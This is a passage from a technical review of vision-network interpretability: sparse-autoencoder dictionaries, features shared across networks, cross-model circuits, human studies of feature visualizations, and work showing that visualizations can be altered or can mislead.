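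The penalty leads the autoencoder away from single units. If a feature activates two units together with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, the penalty for reconstructing this pattern from the units themselves is (0.6 + 0.8)λ = 1.4λ. With one direction of length 1 that points at the pattern, the penalty is only λ. If the pattern is common, the autoencoder reduces the penalty by learning a direction for it.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as the units they covered. Gorton tested the directions on artificial curves with many orientations and radii, as earlier researchers had tested the units. Some learned directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded at orientations where no single unit did. Someone searching only for matching units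 would have concluded that InceptionV1 lacks detectors for those orientations, although the layer represents them.

The number of missing detectors is harder to interpret, because if InceptionV1 represents curve orientation as one continuous quantity, as *Structuring Sparsity* suggests, a larger dictionary can always divide the circle of orientations more finely.

Gorton also found that the autoencoder could separate mixed units. Unit 359 of module 3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions: one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Suspecting that the third was an error, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty grew, the maximum response of the mixed direction fell and those of the two separate curve directions rose. This supports the idea that the unit mixes two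 features, but it shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the size of the penalty.

InceptionV1's modules process their input in parallel branches. To save computation, Gorton first trained on one branch of modules 3a and 3b, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch whose filters suited it. A later experiment on all the branches of 3b found that many features spread across several branches. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features spread across layers. The evidence that InceptionV1 has features that do not appear in its single units is good, but Gorton gives selected examples from only one network and does not count how many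 such features there are.

### One dictionary for several networks

The dictionaries of two networks are hard to compare because each direction is a list of weights on that network's own units. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes this problem in nine copies of a small language model with different random starting weights. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always guessing their average. The features appeared to match only after an unknown rotation, as in the example of cat and car units.

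Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid having to find the rotation afterwards by training one dictionary for several networks. Each network *i* has its own encoder, which turns its activations *A*⁽ⁱ⁾ into a code *Z*, a list of strengths for the shared features. Each network *j* has its own decoder, *D*⁽ʲ⁾, which turns the code back into that network's activations. At every training step, the method picks one network at random, encodes its activations on a batch of photographs, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all the networks from that one code. The loss adds up the errors:

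$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-Z\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F,\qquad Z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\text{encoder}_i(A^{(i)})\big).$$

TopK makes each code sparse by setting all but its *K* largest entries to zero, rather than by adding a sparsity penalty. Suppose entry 200 stands for dog faces. The loss is low when any network's activations for a dog's face turn on entry 200 and each decoder has learned the direction that represents dog faces in its own network.

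Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and the ViT from ImageNet labels. All three are transformers, so the experiment does not directly show what convolutional networks share. Each network's code could reconstruct the other networks' activations better than a constant guess, though not as well as its own.

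To measure how evenly the networks use feature *k*, the researchers calculated

$$\mathrm{FE}_k=\frac{1}{\log 3}\left(p_1\log\frac{1}{p_1}+p_2\log\frac{1}{p_2}+p_3\log\frac{1}{p_3}\right),$$

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the fractions of the feature's activations that come from each of the three networks. The score is 1 if all three networks use the feature equally often and 0 if only one uses it. If two use it equally and the third never does, it is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. More than 1,000 of the features scored at the top of the scale. A second group peaked near 0.6, as one would expect of features that two networks share, and few scored below 0.2.

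The networks can use a feature equally but on different images, so the team also counted how often all three activated a feature at the same place. For roughly the 100 features that mattered most for reconstruction, this happened in 50% to 80% of cases. Overall, the proportion was only 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2. Most of a network's activations of these supposedly shared features therefore had no counterpart in at least one of the other two networks.

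Some features were almost exclusive to one network. DINOv2 had features for converging lines, depth and the corners of box-like objects. SigLIP had one that responded both to star shapes and to the word "star", which fits its training on captions.

### Whether the method imposes the agreement

Training one dictionary on several networks could itself create the apparent agreement between them. The loss favors entries that help predict the activations of all the networks, and each network's decoder can map an entry to whichever direction correlates with it. A single entry could therefore represent fur in one network and dogs in another.

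Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders that they trained on each network alone. They paired the directions one-to-one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the shared features, 38% matched one in the ViT's own autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random directions gave no matches. The shared dictionary therefore recovers some of the directions found in each network alone. The features that were most often active in all three networks at once matched better than the rest.

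The team takes the low overall overlap to mean that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses. It could equally mean that joint training distorts some features to make them shared. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because in a space of several hundred dimensions they almost never come within 0.5 of a given direction. Comparing two autoencoders trained separately on the same network would give a more informative baseline.

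The dictionary was trained only on ImageNet, but it also worked on other images. The proportion of variance it reconstructed was 77% on ImageNet and 75% on photographs of faces for DINOv2, and 59% and 45% for the ViT. These tests used the same three networks. Testing a new network would require training another encoder and decoder, which would reintroduce the problem.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 models separately, 99 of them convolutional, and compared the results afterwards. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through each model and made a table *S* of how similar every pair of photographs was in its second-to-last layer. They then approximated the table as *WW*ᵀ, where *W* has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column, or dimension, gives every photograph a weight. For example, one dimension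 might give high weights to animals and another to red objects.

Since every dimension is a list of weights for the same photographs, the researchers could compare dimensions across models without aligning any units. They paired the dimensions of two models one-to-one, calculated the squared cosine similarity of each pair, and averaged each dimension's scores across the 161 other models. They corrected for the agreement that shuffled photographs would produce. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of one model agreed at a median of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of a perfect match.

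Several controls make this the strongest evidence that training leads networks to some of the same features:

- Untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale, as did random noise and raw pixels.
- Using only 20% of the models kept almost the same ranking of scores (a correlation of 0.97). Leaving out whole families of models gave 0.83.
- Photographs of objects in cluttered scenes gave a correlation of 0.81 with the original ranking of models.

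The more widely shared dimensions were also easier to interpret. People looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether they had an object, a concept or a visual appearance in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped photographs by objects or concepts, such as animals and food.

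Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted how many widely shared dimensions a model had. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet, the type of architecture made no significant difference either. These results do not support the idea that larger networks are more alike, although the team did not test the number of layers separately.

In Thasarathan and colleagues' shared dictionary, features that the networks activated together tended to contribute more to reconstruction (a correlation of 0.63). Mahner and colleagues analysed each network separately and found almost no relationship between how widely a dimension was shared and how much it contributed to its model's similarity table (0.01). The joint loss used to train the shared dictionary favours features useful to every network, which may explain the difference. The two studies also used different measures,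 and Mahner and colleagues' decomposition into 50 non-negative dimensions cannot recover features stored in superposition.

This method starts from whole-layer similarities, so it also gives the same result if a network's units are rotated. It therefore shows that networks share features, but not whether those features lie in single units.

### Shared circuits

Two networks could have the same features and still use them differently. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, compared the circuits of pairs of large vision models in 2026. Their method builds on cross-layer transcoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes these as sparse models that replace the feedforward layers of a transformer. A feature that reads from layer ℓ can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so the reconstructed output of layer ℓ′ is

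$$\hat y_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}\sum_j z_\ell^{\,j}\,W_j^{\ell\to\ell'},$$

where *z* is the strength of feature *j* and *W* is the direction it writes. Researchers can then trace which features lead to a network's decision. Thasarathan and Kowal's team extended the transcoders across models as well as layers, training them both to reproduce the networks' outputs and to use few features. They call the result Universal Circuits.

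For each class, they pruned the circuit in each model of a pair and kept the features that appeared in both. These shared features, typically a few hundred per pair, reached 89% to 98% of the full circuit's accuracy in both models.

Hundreds of other features in each pair's shared dictionary appeared in only one model's circuit. The researchers conclude that the models represent the same concepts but weight them differently. The unshared features may still be important even though accuracy was high without them, since a circuit can contain several ways to reach the same answer, and the unshared features might also do well alone.

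The team also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second model. This is better evidence of shared features than reconstruction is, because correlated but different features would be less likely to work after the transfer. However, transcoders were developed for transformers, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies them to vision transformers too, so the findings may not extend to convolutional networks such as InceptionV1.

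A circuit can also reproduce a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings are known. Transcoders can replace the model's multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers, and common sparsity penalties encourage this. Two networks that work differently could therefore appear to share a circuit because the method found the same shortcuts for both.

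Similar answers can also come from different circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that Qwen language models compare numbers using a few attention heads, while other model families spread the comparison over more components and do it earlier.

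## What feature visualizations of one network show about another

Most published feature visualizations show units of InceptionV1, so people who use them to understand a ResNet or a vision transformer assume that something carries over. They may be assuming any of four things:

- The other network has the same features, such as curve detectors.
- The procedure that makes the images works on the other network.
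- The images help people predict a unit's responses as much as they do for InceptionV1.
- The other network is about as interpretable as InceptionV1.

Any of these can be true without the others. A ResNet could contain the same curve detectors as InceptionV1 even if feature visualization produces only noise for the ResNet's. Two networks could share their clearest features but differ in how many unclear units they have.

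### Tests with people on InceptionV1

The earliest measurements of how much feature visualizations help people used only InceptionV1. Borowski and colleagues asked ten people to pick which of two photographs activated a unit more. Participants were right 92% of the time with natural exemplars as reference images, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no reference images. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars than with synthetic images, and more often very confident.

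Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline. The query images were also photographs, which might seem to give the baseline an unfair advantage, but the researchers argue that this is the right test because people want explanations of how units behave on natural images.

A second experiment used the same network and procedure with 23 people. The score with photographs was 91%, almost the same as in the first experiment, but the score with synthetic images fell to 72%. A single score for synthetic images is therefore a rough measure.

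Critics had suspected that researchers publish only their most attractive visualizations, so Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen units with units that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (*p* = 0.18) or photographs (*p* = 0.59). Published examples may be fairly representative of InceptionV1, although the experiment was small and could have missed a modest difference. The result does not show that they are representative of other networks, which Borowski and colleagues left to future work. They also warned that their task cannot measure how useful visualizations are for comparing networks.

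Synthetic images might still have an advantage that this task does not measure, because they are supposed to show only what causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

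| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the key patch | 66% to 67% |

Synthetic images helped participants, but no more than other types of reference image did. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. A strategy of always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, without any information about the unit. Scores varied much more from unit to unit than between types of reference image.

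### Retuning the procedure for seven networks

For their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues had to make feature visualization work on networks other than InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had chosen the settings for InceptionV1, and the team found that these did not suit the others. The best settings depended on the network and on the unit's position in it, and sometimes differed between two units in the same layer. Using the same settings everywhere would have favoured some networks over others.

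The team adjusted two settings. One was the number of optimisation steps. The procedure now took at least 2,500 steps, tracked the size of the gradient, and stopped when the gradient's average over a long window was no longer shrinking. The other was the weight δ on the term that rewards differences between the images for one unit. A large weight reveals more of what a unit responds to, but it also pulls the images away from those that activate the unit most. For each unit, the team looked for the largest weight whose images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph:

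$$\delta^{*}=\max\big\{\delta : a(X_\delta)\ \ge\ \max_{\text{photographs } x} a(x)\big\},$$

where *X*_δ is the set of images made with weight δ and *a* is the unit's activation. The search tried 1, 10, 100 and so on until a weight failed, then halved the remaining interval six times. If 10 worked and 100 failed, for example, this would locate the limit to within about 1.4.

This retuning makes the images comparable in how strongly they activate their units, but not in how easily people can read them. The team could not revisit every design choice, so they left other parts of the procedure as they were for InceptionV1.

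Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in all seven networks that the team tested with both. The team did not test synthetic images for the two vision transformers because the usual procedure produced incoherent pictures. A published alternative for transformers produced intelligible pictures only when it added large amounts of noise, which the team regarded as close to a random search for activating images.

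The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did much better than the ordinary one with synthetic images, and scored significantly higher than every other network except InceptionV1. This fits an older idea that feature visualization often finds adversarial patterns instead of meaningful ones, and finds fewer of them in networks trained to resist them. The two ResNets share an architecture, so how well feature visualization works depends on training as well as design. Even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

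People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood a synthetic image. Confident answers were more often right for almost every network when people saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw synthetic images.

The retuning may also only partly explain why more accurate networks scored lower with synthetic images but not with photographs. If their units were harder to understand, both scores would probably have fallen. Instead, a procedure developed on InceptionV1 may make worse pictures for networks that differ more from it.

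### Procedures for newer architectures

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence of this problem in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They report that deeper networks need more and larger random transformations during optimisation, and that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 procedure fails on modern networks no matter how many are added.

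Their explanation concerns fine detail. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark bands). The 2017 procedure adjusts both and boosts the coarse waves. Fel and colleagues made an image for each of the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer and found much more energy in the fine waves of these images than in those of ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in images made from older networks such as VGG.

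Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes *r* at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random crop with added noise. The choice is based on earlier experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

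The team tested the images on 174 people with a version of the covered-photograph task, using output units from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In a pilot, the original placement of the squares often hid only background, which let people without reference images answer 83% correctly. In the main experiment, the team therefore put the second square on another object or another part of the same object.

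MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 or 2.5, depending on whether a mask hid the unimportant parts of the image. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right 75% or 79% of the time. Images from the 2017 procedure gave no significant improvement over no images.

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and the older procedure does not. Their analysis only partly supports this, because it estimates one effect for each procedure across all three networks, including VGG-16. A model that let the effect differ between networks fitted about equally well. The analysis shows that the older procedure did poorly overall, but not that it does worse on deeper networks.

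Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, depart further from the original idea. Instead of maximising a unit's activation, their method makes an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a class, the photographs come from that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. For each channel, the method sorts the activations of the new image, *z*, and of the photographs, *z*′, and compares them rank by rank:

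$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)}-z'_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where *z*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. An image that repeats a dog's eye fifty times has far more high activations than a photograph with two eyes, so the method penalises it. To keep out things that merely accompany a feature, such as grass behind a bird's beak, the researchers also weight activations by how much they contribute to the target unit.

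They made images for the output units of several networks and used a separate model, CLIP, to name the class in each image. The table shows how often CLIP was right on these images and on real photographs.

| Network | 2017 procedure | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
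| Vision transformer (ViT-L/32) | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The older procedures missed their stated goal for units inside a ResNet-50. Across 90 such units, images from the 2017 procedure and from MACO produced lower activation on average than the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The 2023 retuning prevented this failure by design, so a poor visualization of a newer network may be due to the settings rather than the unit.

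Görgün and colleagues tested 42 people on nine randomly chosen inner units of a ResNet-50. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 procedure. The test compared only synthetic images, so it does not show whether VITAL explains a unit better than the photographs it imitates.

VITAL's images also depend on the reference photographs, which makes it harder to use them to compare networks. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set for ResNet-50, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. Two networks given the same reference photographs might therefore produce similar images even if their features differ. VITAL still failed on some classes for the vision transformer, including scorpions and water snakes.

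*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also proposes a single procedure for convolutional networks and vision transformers, covering intermediate layers as well as outputs. Pictures from these procedures for newer architectures are not directly comparable with the published pictures of InceptionV1, which were made with the 2017 procedure. A fair comparison would need the same method on both networks.

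### Showing one network's images to another

Another way to test what carries over is to make an image for one network and give it to others. For 500 ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues made images for the output units of a ResNetV2 and a vision transformer, then measured how often six other networks recognised the intended class.

| Network classifying the images | ResNetV2 images, 2017 procedure | ResNetV2 images, MACO | Transformer images, 2017 procedure | Transformer images, MACO |
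|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 36% | 93% | 37% | 48% |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Xception | 64% | 97% | 62% | 73% |
| EfficientNet | 21% | 82% | 25% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 93% | 55% | 84% |
| DenseNet | 25% | 93% | 31% | 66% |

On average, the six networks recognised 38% of the ResNetV2 images from the 2017 procedure and 91% of those from MACO. Both sets of images came from the same network, so low recognition by other networks does not show that the networks have different features. MACO images also have the frequency profile of photographs, which may make them easier for any network trained on photographs to recognise.

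High recognition is also weak evidence of shared features. All the networks learned the same 1,000 labels, so the output unit for "goose" in one has a counterpart in the others by design. Hidden units may not have counterparts, and the test did not cover them.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) studied hidden layers using synthesised images and sounds. Each produced the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. For late stages, people often could not recognise the results. An image could produce the same activations as a photograph of a dog, for example, while looking nothing like one.

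Other networks' recognition of these stimuli was a good predictor of human recognition. The researchers conclude that each network ignores some differences that its task does not require it to ignore, and that these vary from network to network. A synthetic image can therefore contain patterns that matter only to the network it came from. People are more likely to recognise an image if several networks do, but other networks failed to recognise many of these images.

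### Visualizations that mislead

Even a clear visualization can misrepresent a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering an InceptionV1 so that its visualizations produced whatever images they chose.

They started with an output unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that feature visualization generates. A new unit *A* combines them. With *k* a large constant, it computes in effect

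$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big).$$

When the input is a photograph, *E* is 1, the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. During feature visualization, *E* is 0, the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. The team gave every unit in the last layer a circuit like this and could make the visualizations show other units' features, or the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

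A second method needed no classifier and relied on the fact that visualizations usually activated units in a ResNet-50 much more strongly than any photograph did. The team added components that stayed at zero for photographs and switched on only at these extreme activations. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They made visualizations for its output units and compared the activations these caused in each earlier layer with the activations from photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class have a similarity of 1, and photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored about 0, so a visualization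 made for "cat" resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes. The similarity rose in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs. Their evidence is too weak to support this for hidden units, because they tested only output units. A visualization of an early unit passes through fewer layers to reach that unit, so there is less opportunity for the network to process it differently from a photograph.

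The team also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, is not in general enough to predict its value elsewhere. For example, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x*¹⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. Images of these extremes would be the same for both functions. Yet at *x* = 0.8, *f* is 0.8 and *g* is about 0.11, so one is near its maximum and the other near its minimum. The proof covers neural networks in general and some much simpler classes of function.

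This limits what visualizations can guarantee, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people do better than chance with visualizations of InceptionV1. The limit matters more for comparisons between networks. Two units with the same visualization may respond differently to most photographs, and two units that respond alike may have different visualizations. Matching visualizations are therefore a reason to compare the units' responses to photographs, as unit matching does, but they can't replace that comparison. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining visualizations with exemplars, though they add that people can manipulate exemplars too.

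### What each view implies for InceptionV1's results

If universality is true, InceptionV1's catalogue of features is a good guide to the features of other networks. The curve detectors found in four networks support this for early layers. But universality does not imply that networks will have similar interpretability scores, because a score averages over all of a network's units, including those it does not share with others.

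Suppose two networks have the same 300 clear units, which people predict correctly 90% of the time, and people predict all other units correctly 60% of the time. If the first network has 100 other units, its average is 82.5%. If the second has 1,700, its average is 64.5%. The networks' scores differ by 18 points even though they share every clear feature. Dravid and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers. Larger models had more shared units, but these made up a smaller fraction of all their units.

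Network Dissection ranks InceptionV1 below VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. If the ranking holds, conclusions from InceptionV1 understate how many nameable concepts the units of deeper networks match. This doesn't apply to the clarity of a typical unit. It may not apply to VGG either, because the best-known visualizations come from an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, and among networks trained on ImageNet, InceptionV1 scored higher than VGG-16.

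In the human study of nine networks, none of the others was easier to understand than InceptionV1. This suggests that results from InceptionV1 do not understate how well people can understand single units in deeper networks. With synthetic images, they probably overstate it, because only the robust ResNet-50 did comparably well. Visualizations made the same way are therefore likely to be less helpful for an ordinary ResNet-50 than for InceptionV1.

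If features lie in combinations of units, the picture of a single InceptionV1 unit may have no counterpart in another network even when the feature does. Comparing the networks would then require visualizing the corresponding direction in each. Thasarathan and colleagues do this with their shared dictionary for three vision transformers. For a chosen feature, they use MACO to synthesise an image for each network that maximises the strength the network's encoder gives the feature. The images show how each network represents features such as curves, animal haunches and the faces of a crowd. Differences between the images can come from the networks or from how well MACO works on each one. Similarities are easier to interpret than when researchers look for resemblances by eye, because the dictionary specifies in advance which features should match. However, training the dictionary may have created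 some of those matches, so the images still need checking against each network's responses to photographs.
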